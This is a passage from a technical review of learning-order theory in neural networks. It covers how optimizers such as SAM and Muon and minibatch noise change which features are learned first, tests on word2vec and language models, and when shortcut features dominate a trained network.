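The order switches at λ ≈ 0.17. This small imbalance is enough because A's final strength is only 0.1, so λ soon exceeds 2u for A, while 2u for B eventually reaches 4. At λ = 1 the network is close to lazy for A but still rich for B, so a single label for the whole network would be misleading.

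The effect of λ also depends on the network's shape. If the layers narrow from input to output, a large positive λ produces lazy training. A large negative λ produces a lazy phase followed by a delayed rich one, because the starting features can't express the solution. The rule governing the order could therefore change during training. Domine and colleagues prove that a standard random initialization approaches their assumed starting condition in wide networks. But they don't expect all of this to hold in nonlinear networks, where a much larger second layer can cause rapid feature learning.

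*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) covers networks of any width with any starting weights, but only when all the inputs lie along one line. It gives a solution in which the squared learning speed is the sum of two terms, the first depending on the input-output correlation and the second on the inputs and the starting weights. This matches the formula above, where the squared rate is (2s)² + λ². The network is in the kernel regime when the second term dominates.

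With only one direction in the data there is no order to predict, but the solution shows what changes during feature learning. Xu and Ziyin identify three mechanisms that are absent from the kernel regime:

- In alignment, the weight vectors of the two layers turn towards each other, which makes the output larger.
- In disalignment, they turn apart, typically because the initial output was too large.
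- In rescaling, the weights grow or shrink.

Xu and Ziyin doubt that rescaling has much to do with learning actual features. They also show that width alone doesn't determine the regime. For any scale of the starting weights, some combination of learning rate and output multiplier leads to feature learning.

### Features that fade after the network learns them

A network can also move from rich training back towards lazy training. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) analyze a very wide two-layer network trained on a target that depends on one hidden direction. They describe the network's state with two numbers, the alignment R between the first-layer weights and the hidden direction, and the size a of the second-layer weights, which all start equal.

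Suppose each hidden unit computes z + (z² − 1) and the target is z − (z² − 1), where z is the input's component along the relevant direction. The network's output is then

aR × z + aR² × (z² − 1)

If a is positive, the linear part can match the target, but the quadratic part has the wrong sign. The network can reduce this error by making R small and a large, which keeps aR near 1 while aR² shrinks. In Imai and colleagues' equations, starting from a = 1, the alignment rises from 0 to about 0.19 within one unit of time, then falls to 0.07 by about t = 430, when a has grown to 10. The loss falls throughout, from 1.50 to 1.40 and then to 1.15, approaching 1.00, the value for a network that fits only the linear part.

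Imai and colleagues prove that the alignment returns to zero under certain conditions on the target, the activation function and the starting weights. When the outcome depends on the starting weights, large second-layer weights lead to this unlearning. The proof assumes that R adjusts much faster than a, an assumption they support mainly with simulations. They also trained real two-layer networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden units for 10,000 steps, and the alignment gradually decayed as predicted. A network can therefore lose features it learned early even while its loss falls steadily.

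### Sharpness-aware minimization

The results so far assume gradient descent, but engineers often use other optimizers. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This is meant to find solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

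Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, show that SAM can make a diagonal linear network learn weak features before strong ones. They consider a single training example in which feature j has size μⱼ. Up to a change in how time is measured, the coefficient of that feature grows at the relative rate

2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n)

where n measures the size of the gradient and increases with the weights. Ordinary gradient descent has ρ = 0, so larger features always grow faster. When n is small, SAM's correction holds back the largest features most.

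One of their examples has features of sizes 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with ρ = 1 and all weights starting at 0.4. The initial growth rates are 3.9, 3.6, 2.8, 1.4 and −0.4, so the weakest feature grows fastest and the strongest one shrinks. As the weights grow, the correction fades and the lead passes from each feature to the next larger one. If the weights start above about 0.77, the strongest feature leads from the start. If they start below about 0.2, all the coefficients shrink to zero and training fails.

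This reversal needs more than one layer, since SAM follows the same path as gradient descent in a one-layer model trained on a single example. The reversal is also temporary in the two-layer network, where SAM's final direction matches that of gradient descent whenever the loss reaches zero. In another version of SAM, which moves every weight by the same amount, a two-layer network never learns a feature whose weights start below ρ, so a weak feature can dominate permanently.

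SAM doesn't reverse the order in every architecture. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) find that it makes learning times more even in linear attention. The effect can be slight in their approximate equations. For features of strength 2 and 1, a starting weight of 0.1 and ρ = 0.043, SAM lengthens the stronger feature's learning time from 2.2 to 3.1 and the weaker one's from 9.0 to 12.8, so the weaker feature still takes about four times as long to learn.

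### Muon and equal learning speeds

Muon is a newer optimizer that developers have used to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. It splits each weight matrix's gradient into singular directions and sets all their strengths to 1. The weights then change as fast along a direction with a weak gradient as along one with a strong gradient.

Researchers usually analyze a simplified Muon without momentum. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear models this version learns every mode at the same speed until the mode reaches its final strength. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) describes the two-layer case. Once the weights have aligned with the modes, each layer's strength grows at a constant rate, so their product grows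 as t². A mode with final strength s finishes at t = √s, and there are no plateaus between modes.

When a two-layer network is trained with Muon on whitened inputs, a mode with s = 1 finishes at t = 1 and a mode with s = 3 finishes at t = 1.73, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. The two modes are equally strong until t = 1, and the s = 1 mode finishes first only because its final strength is lower. If inputs A and B have final strengths of 0.1 and 2, the network half-learns A at t = 0.22 and B at t = 1. Neither the input variances nor the covariances alone determine this order.

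Finishing order also depends on the architecture. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that simplified Muon trains all the heads of a linear attention model together. Learning a feature of strength λ takes time proportional to λ^(−1/3), so the strongest feature finishes first in this model. A feature eight times weaker takes twice as long, compared with roughly 64 times as long under gradient descent from small weights.

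Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the full Muon optimizer on a nonlinear network. They added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the label. The network trained with Muon started using the pixel early, while the one trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer. On digits without the pixel, gradient descent did better if the pixel had been faint in training, because the digit was then the stronger feature. Muon did better if the pixel had been bright, because it didn't concentrate on the pixel.

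This helps reconcile the result with an experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues that favoured Muon. In their images of digits, colour matched the label 99% of the time and dominated the main directions of variation. Networks trained with Muon improved sooner on the digits whose colour didn't match their label. In both experiments, Muon seems to weaken the advantage of the strongest feature, whether or not designers want the network to use it.

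Learning everything at once may also make a network generalize less well. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. They suggest that learning in stages helps a network find structure that related tasks share.

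### Minibatch noise

Changing the optimizer's update rule can change the order, but adding sampling noise to gradient descent seems to matter less. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model this as a random disturbance added to gradient flow. In a two-layer network with noiseless labels, the variance of the disturbance along a mode is proportional to

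(learning rate / batch size) × u²(s − u)²

This is zero when the network has learned none of the mode (u = 0) and when it has learned all of it (u = s). Noise therefore has little effect on modes that haven't yet grown and doesn't undo those already learned. The noise is greatest at u = s/2, so a peak in the noise along a mode is a sign that the network will soon finish learning it.

In simulations of a six-layer linear network, stochastic gradient descent learned five modes in the same order as full gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but took longer. The noise model was less reliable about timing. In one comparison, actual stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the model took about 30.

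The derivation assumes whitened inputs, balanced layers and weights aligned with the modes. Corlouer and colleagues found the same qualitative behaviour when balance and alignment held only approximately. Their result is for fully connected linear networks, and they cite earlier work in which noise pushed diagonal networks towards solutions that use fewer inputs.

### What a forecast needs to specify

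Anyone forecasting a learning order needs to know at least the following:

- **Data statistics.** A lazy forecast needs the variances and correlations of the inputs. A rich one also needs each feature's relationship with the target, and both need the number of training examples.
- **Architecture.** This includes the depth, the width, the activation function and whether features share a pathway.
- **Initialization.** The overall size of the weights, the balance between layers and any earlier training all matter. So does the way the weights scale with width. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, compared two scaling schemes in deep linear networks. Under the standard neural tangent scheme, the time at which learned directions stood out from the random weights depended strongly on width. Under μP, a scheme designed to preserve feature learning in wide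 networks, it was much more consistent. A small trial network is therefore a better guide to a large one under μP.
- **Optimizer.** The forecast has to use the actual update rule, including settings such as SAM's ρ.
- **Learning rate.** The forecast needs the rate for each layer and the schedule over time. With a constant step size η, Muon keeps overshooting, and a two-layer linear network can't settle on modes weaker than about η² until the step size falls. The schedule can then decide when the network finishes learning its weakest features.

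## Do the predictions match networks trained on real data?

In a convincing test of these theories on a real network, researchers would calculate the learning order from statistics of the training data, state it before training, and use natural data rather than data built to suit the theory. Most published tests meet only one or two of these conditions.

### Pixel averages before shapes

Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues found in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) that a linear classifier can account for almost all of a deep network's improvement during the first passes through the training data. This fits the idea that networks learn simple functions first, but it doesn't show which linear pattern they learn first.

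In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) looked at statistics of the data instead. For a class of images, the mean gives each pixel's average brightness, and the covariance describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on a series of synthetic datasets, each a closer approximation to the real images. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real images as networks trained on real images. They called the tendency to learn low-order statistics first a distributional simplicity bias. They derived it for a single neuron on synthetic data, then observed it in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

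Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In their first test, they made the smallest edits they could to give images of one class the low-order statistics (means and covariances) of another. A dog edited to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur, so a network that recognizes shapes should almost never classify it as a goldfish. But after about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with 10% by chance.

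The second test used random images that matched a class's means and covariances but had as little other structure as possible. To a person, the CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, but networks classified many of them correctly early in training. On some datasets, some networks did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. Accuracy on these independent-pixel images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. By the end of training, accuracy on the altered images had often dropped below chance, presumably because the networks had learned to rely on higher-order statistics.

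Belrose and colleagues explain the order by expanding the loss in powers of each image's deviation from the mean image. The nth term is divided by n!, so the low-order terms should dominate at the start of training. This argument is informal and doesn't predict timing. It also ranks only broad types of statistic, so it can't predict whether a network will first use the colour of the sky or the colour of the grass, which are both pixel averages.

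### Single words before word sequences

The equivalent statistics for text are n-gram frequencies, or how often each sequence of n tokens (words or word pieces) occurs. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies correspond exactly to the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of text encoded as numbers. They then generated text that matched the training data of the Pythia language models only in its single-token frequencies or only in its token-pair frequencies.

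The models' loss reached its lowest point first on the single-token text and then on the token-pair text, both between about steps 64 and 256. The losses then rose until about step 1,000. The random seed made little difference. In the larger models, the losses later fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second drop to in-context learning, in which a model infers patterns from the text in front of it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, in-context learning of the token-pair text appeared after step 8,000.

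*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found a similar order on natural sentences. The study examined 1,418 saved versions of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two other architectures. The models' word probabilities first came to match single-word frequencies, then word-pair frequencies, and so on up to sequences of five words. At the peak of the first phase, a regression on word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity to the context explained 86–98% of the variation in these probabilities, and it still explained at least half at the end of training.

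The timing was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. Michaelov and colleagues computed the n-gram frequencies from the training data, but they had no formula for predicting from them when each phase would begin. The study also included only small models of the two other architectures.

Counting sequences much longer than five words is impractical, but Rende, Gerace and colleagues found a way to test more complicated patterns in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024). In a three-word interaction, two context words together change the probability of a third in a way that their separate effects can't explain. Rende and colleagues trained special transformers that, with n layers, can represent interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 words, so two,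 four and six layers allow 3, 9 and 33. They used these transformers to produce "clones" of a dataset that keep only the simpler interactions.

They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written children's stories, and tested it on the clones. Its loss was the same on every clone until about step 6,000. The loss hardly improved on the three-word clone after step 10,000, levelled off on the nine-word clone at about step 30,000, and was still falling on the 33-word clone at step 100,000. They found a similar pattern in Wikipedia text and in a small model that predicts the next word. Here too the theory gives no time scales, as Rende and colleagues acknowledge. Their method for sampling the clones may also have left some unwanted correlations in the text.

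### Do different models learn skills in the same order?

Developers are more interested in skills than in word sequences, which are easy to count. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when ten public models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, first exceeded 80% accuracy on each of 91 small tasks. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

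Copying came first, followed by simple text operations such as changing case, then word forms, translation and harder combinations. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. At the average, two models disagree about the order of roughly one pair of skills in five, if ties are rare. The correlation was 0.87 for two models trained on very different mixtures, one oriented towards code and the other towards natural language. Watching an earlier model train may therefore be a practical way to forecast the order in which a later one learns skills, even without a theory.

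Part of this agreement may come from the scoring. Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks that a model never learned at the end of its order, so tasks too hard for every model count as agreement. The correlations also dropped substantially when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fraction of its own best score. They argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach its low best score early.

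The main prediction was that a model learns a combined task no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others, the model learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three it learned the combined task before both. All three involved finding a word's first letter. The researchers based the prediction on how they had constructed the tasks, not on how often the skills appear in the training data.

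Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. On average, the predictions explained 68–84% of the variation over training, depending on the model. But this method needs the other tasks' learning curves and internal activity from prompts that the model answers correctly. It fills in a missing curve for a model that has already trained, so it isn't a forecast made before training.

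### Which topics word2vec learns, and when

The strongest test so far uses word2vec, a method from 2013 that represents each word as a vector, called an embedding. Training pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes apart those of randomly paired words. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solved a close approximation of this method.

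They replaced the loss with the first terms of its Taylor expansion, used one set of vectors where word2vec has two, and reweighted the word pairs so that every pair counts equally. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose inner products match a fixed matrix. Let P be how often two words occur near each other, and let Q be how often they would do so by chance. With the simplest weighting, the matrix entry for the pair is

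M = (P − Q) / (½(P + Q))

This value is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that, and −2 for words that never do. The older theory of word2vec used the logarithm of P/Q, which is minus infinity for words that never occur together. Approximating the matrix of these logarithms wastes much of the model's limited capacity on rare pairs.

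The modes are the eigenvectors of M. As in a two-layer linear network, they grow along S-curves, with the largest eigenvalue first. A mode with eigenvalue λ and starting strength u₀ is half learned at about

t = (1/λ) ln(λ/u₀)

This derivation doesn't need whitened inputs. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the reweighting does for text what whitening does for images. They prove the result for starting vectors that already align with the modes, but their derivation for small random vectors is not yet rigorous.

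They tested the theory on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per vector. They interpreted each mode by looking at the words closest to it. The table ranks some of the modes by their size in the trained embeddings, and the theory predicts that they are learned in the same order.

| Theme of the nearest words | Rank in the simplified model | Rank in word2vec |
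|---|---|---|
| Personal names, as in biographies | 1 | 1 |
| Government | 2 | 2 |
| Geography | 3 | 3 |
| Warfare | 10 | 11 |
| Study, skills and competitions | 11 | 12 |
| Britain | 12 | 13 |

The predicted growth curves closely matched the simplified model, including the constant factors, even though training used random batches and fairly large starting vectors. They also matched word2vec itself well, but only qualitatively, and word2vec's modes mixed slightly during training. On a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", word2vec scored 68.0% and the simplified model 65.1%. Vectors computed directly from M, without training, scored 66.3%, while those from the older logarithmic matrix scored 8.4%.

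Computing and factorizing M to make the forecast took about ten minutes on a home graphics card, whereas training a model took about two hours.

The clean sequence depends on the reweighting. For arbitrary weights, nobody has a formula for which modes the model learns or when. The choice of loss can also remove the order entirely. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) simulates a simplified next-word predictor and finds that the predictor learns all the modes at the same time under one weighted version of the squared loss.

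A forecast for word2vec may not hold for other language models either. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared a recurrent language model's internal representations over training and found that it learned parts of speech before topics. Word2vec's leading modes, by contrast, are topics. Grammar may be less prominent in word2vec's statistics because they ignore the order of nearby words.

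Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work on self-supervised learning from unlabelled images. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) reports the same S-shaped growth of separate modes. Its theory applies to a linearized network, whereas word2vec is already a two-layer linear model.

### Concepts spread over many modes

Of the feature-learning studies described here, only the word2vec study comes close to meeting all three conditions. The kernel formula for raw image data also forecasts from statistics, but mainly for models whose features stay fixed.

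| Study | Order predicted in advance? | Calculated from data statistics? | Natural training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinetti and colleagues | Only by type of statistic | No | Partly; also synthetic approximations |
| Belrose and colleagues | Only by type of statistic | No | Yes, but with artificial test data |
| Rende and colleagues | Only by size of interaction | No | Wikipedia yes, TinyStories no |
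| Michaelov and colleagues | By sequence length, from earlier studies | Frequencies yes, times no | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Only parts before combinations | No | Yes, but with constructed test tasks |
| Karkada and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even in word2vec, the modes are not always concepts that a person would name. The words nearest to its 100th mode include "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", which have no obvious theme. A familiar concept can also be spread over several modes. Karkada and colleagues examined differences between related words, such as "went" minus "going". A handful of modes accounted for most of this difference, and many of them had to do with history or change over time. As the model learned more modes, the shared direction for a concept first became clearer and then noisier, so there is no single time at which the concept is learned.

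In larger models, researchers don't have a matrix like M to start from. Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training example. Searching a trained model for separate skills doesn't fully solve this, because the results often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret, as Liu and colleagues note.

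The loss curve doesn't show the steps either. In the next-word model that Rende and colleagues trained, the loss fell in a single decline even though the model learned simple interactions before complex ones. The word2vec formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and every mode starts at a strength of one millionth. The first three modes are half learned at about t = 14, 26 and 38. The first mode takes about 4 units of time to grow from 10% to 90% of its final strength, but the tenth takes 44. Around the tenth mode, a new mode reaches its halfway point roughly every 10 units, so about four modes are growing at once and their steps merge into a smooth curve.

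## Does a shortcut that is learned first stay in control?

A network that learns a shortcut first may or may not still rely on it when training ends. In Pesme and Flammarion's two-input example, the network stopped using its first feature once it began to use the second. But the cleaning robot mostly relied on rugs however long it trained, because rugs and dirt always appeared together. A forecast of learning order predicts which feature a network learns first, but designers mostly care about which one it relies on at the end of training.

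Both outcomes depend on counterexamples, meaning training examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Let c be their share of the data. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that a network in the lazy regime initially learns the shortcut faster if

shortcut strength × (1 − 2c) > strength of the intended feature

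A shortcut twice as strong as the intended feature is therefore learned first if fewer than a quarter of the examples contradict it. Likewise, in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the response to the background alone settled much sooner than the response to the bird alone. The theorem covers only an initial period of training, not how training ends.

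### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on one example is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The example then pulls on the weights with a strength of

g(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

With logistic loss, the gradient from each example is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin by which the network classifies the example correctly. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, so a network learns almost nothing more from examples it already classifies correctly and confidently. If an easy feature is enough to classify them this way, a harder feature in the same examples gets very little gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

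Suppose an easy feature appears in every example and a harder one in only a tenth of them, and both always point to the correct label. A linear model gives them weights w₁ and w₂, which start at zero and follow

dw₁/dt = 0.9 g(w₁) + 0.1 g(w₁ + w₂)

dw₂/dt = 0.1 g(w₁ + w₂)

| Time t | Easy feature's weight | Harder feature's weight | Harder feature's weight without the easy feature |
|---|---|---|---|
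| 10 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.54 | 4.6 |

By t = 100, each example's pull on the weights has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01. The harder feature's weight keeps growing, but too slowly to correct the prediction for a new example in which the easy feature points the wrong way.

Under squared loss, a lazy network learns its modes independently. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, show that under cross-entropy the modes affect one another. They say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in the lazy regime when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly, although the proof uses approximate training equations.

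They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two curved groups of points. When a straight line could just barely separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. When they shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the groups, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Training for longer, switching to the Adam optimizer or adding standard regularizers did not make the first network use the vertical coordinate.

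The researchers' remedy is to penalize large outputs, which keeps the margins small enough that the gradient doesn't vanish. They tested it by training networks to sort coloured digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using shape alone could reach at most 75%. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and training with the penalty gave 68.4%. When the images contained only colour, both networks scored 9.4%. The network trained with the penalty had therefore learned the shortcut just as well, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh them. The researchers used the test images to tune the penalty, so a designer who didn't know about the shortcut might do worse.

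### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had already reported cases in which networks ignored the harder features entirely. The researchers checked this with a feature-randomization test, which shuffles one feature's values among the test examples and keeps everything else the same. If performance falls to chance, the network depends on that feature alone, and if performance doesn't change, the network ignores it.

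In one dataset, a single threshold on the first input separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 inputs also determined the class, but only through five alternating bands. Shuffling the first input reduced the networks' performance to chance, but shuffling all 49 banded inputs had no effect on it. The result was the same with 249 banded inputs. Image networks behaved similarly when each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. They relied only on the digit, although one of them could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

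The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another version, the simple input could give at most 95% accuracy and each banded input could give 100%. The networks used only the simple input and reached about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was 98–99.9%, so they had probably memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning the bands. Networks trained without the simple input reached 100% test accuracy with the same number of examples.

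Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with one simple input and one three-band input, both perfectly predictive. Their theorem describes the network after a fixed number of training steps and doesn't cover longer training or unreliable shortcuts.

### An exclusive-or task with a shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a network from its random start until the shortcut dominates. The inputs are d coin flips of ±1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match (exclusive-or). The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share c of examples. The remaining inputs are noise. Neither of the first two inputs correlates with the label on its own, but the shortcut does, with a covariance of 1 − 2c.

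The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains both layers at once on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Most earlier proofs about shortcuts relied on a modified training method or assumed lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values.

In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's output weight and shortcut weight come to have the same sign. In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The exclusive-or weights can also grow exponentially, but the push that starts them is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer equals the shortcut on nearly every input. In the third phase, which takes up most of training, the margins on ordinary examples are large, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly and the exclusive-or weights almost stop growing.

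The theorem covers a training run that would be long enough to learn the exclusive-or rule if there were no shortcut. As d grows, accuracy on ordinary examples tends to 1 and accuracy on counterexamples tends to 0. The proof requires small starting weights, large batches and a share of counterexamples that shrinks faster than 1/ln d. Because the result applies to vanishingly rare counterexamples and a fixed training length, it doesn't show that the shortcut stays in control forever.

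LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrated the phases with a network of 10 hidden units and d = 100. The learning rate was 0.05, each batch had 5,000 examples, and 10% of the examples were counterexamples. The shortcut weights grew as predicted, and the exclusive-or weights stayed small.

The condition on counterexamples matters because they limit how large the shortcut's margin can become. Growth stops when the average margin reaches

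γ = ln((1 − c)/c)

which is 2.2 for 10% counterexamples and 4.6 for 1%. If the share stays constant as d grows, the shortcut weights can overshoot this ceiling and shrink again, which leaves some gradient for the exclusive-or rule. In simulations with enough counterexamples, several hidden units learned the rule at around step 500, and with the largest shares the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Units with large exclusive-or weights had small shortcut weights, and vice versa, so the network kept the shortcut in separate units.

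LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. They support it with a calculation for one idealized unit whose shortcut weight has already reached the ceiling. Its exclusive-or weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2c(1 − c)γ

and overtakes the shortcut weight after a time ln(√γ/w₀)/R, where w₀ is its starting value. With w₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Share of counterexamples | Shortcut's margin ceiling | Time until the exclusive-or weight overtakes |
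|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 570 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 4,350 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, a time of 84 is about 1,700 steps. The correction eventually happens for any fixed share of counterexamples above zero, but once counterexamples are rare, it takes seven or eight times as long if they become ten times rarer.

### What counterexamples teach, and what stays behind

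*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives a similar slowdown more simply. If a fraction c of the examples are counterexamples, then once the shortcut is fully learned, each ordinary example contributes c to the harder feature's gradient and each counterexample contributes 1 − c. The two groups contribute equally in total, however few counterexamples there are. The average contribution is 2c(1 − c), compared with 0.5 without the shortcut. The harder feature's gradient is therefore 4c(1 − c) times its normal size, which is 36% for 10% counterexamples and 4% for 1%.

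To test this, Qiu and colleagues used a shortcut that was the product of four coin flips and an intended feature that was the product of ten others. With unlimited fresh data, a two-layer network learned the intended feature perfectly even when only 1% of the examples were counterexamples, but it took much longer. A shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature also slowed learning. With limited data, the delay led to worse final accuracy.

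The shortcut often remained in the network after the intended feature had taken over. With few counterexamples, a classifier retrained on the last layer could still recover the shortcut after long training, but with about 40% counterexamples the shortcut faded. Keeping the shortcut also lowers the loss. With 10% counterexamples, the shortcut margin that minimizes Qiu and colleagues' formula is 2.2 before the network learns the intended feature and about 1.1 once the network is confident in that feature. The intended feature outweighs the shortcut on clear examples, but the shortcut might determine the answer when the intended feature is faint.

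As in the exclusive-or simulations, the two features occupied mostly separate units. This helps explain why retraining only the last layer, on data in which the shortcut is right half the time, improves accuracy on counterexamples. The retraining reduces the weights from the shortcut's units. Other repair methods stop training early and treat the examples the network gets wrong as likely counterexamples. These failed when both features were staircases, because the network learned the two together.

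### When the less reliable feature wins

In these experiments the shortcut was easier to learn, but researchers measured "easier" differently each time. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two features and made one more available by scaling up its values. They then compared how much each network relied on that feature with how much the statistically optimal classifier did.

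When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, as with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but had values 64 times larger. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had little. The cleaning robot's linear model preferred the larger input, but its inputs always agreed, so many different weights fitted the data equally well. Hermann and colleagues' features were sometimes wrong, so a fully trained linear model has a single best solution that doesn't depend on how the inputs are scaled.

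For two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime, they derived which feature has more influence, using an approximate kernel and data with little spread. It is the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. If the intended feature is right 90% of the time, its μ is 1.28. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so it has more influence if its scale is at least 1.24 times the intended feature's. For a shortcut that is right 70% of the time, the scale must be about 2.4 times as large. The difference in influence first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

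Image networks showed the same trade-off. On the Waterbirds dataset, they relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the bird larger or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting. A designer could make such changes without finding any counterexamples, but would first have to suspect the background.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate when researchers measure availability from a trained network's kernel. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label. When the data contain several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later.

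### More data can end one shortcut and begin another

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a trained network will use without following the course of training. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions on N training labels:

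total cost = description + N × bits per label

A shortcut has a short description but leaves more errors to correct. Suppose a colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, so correcting its errors takes another 0.47 bits per label. A shape rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 98% of the time, so its corrections take 0.14 bits per label. The shape rule gives a shorter total description after about 5,950 examples. If colour were right only 80% of the time, this would happen after about 3,360. If it were right 99% of the time, the shape rule's total would always be longer.

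A feature's description length is hard to measure directly, so Marty and colleagues estimate it by training networks on growing datasets in which only that feature predicts the label. They then add up the excess loss until the network has learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

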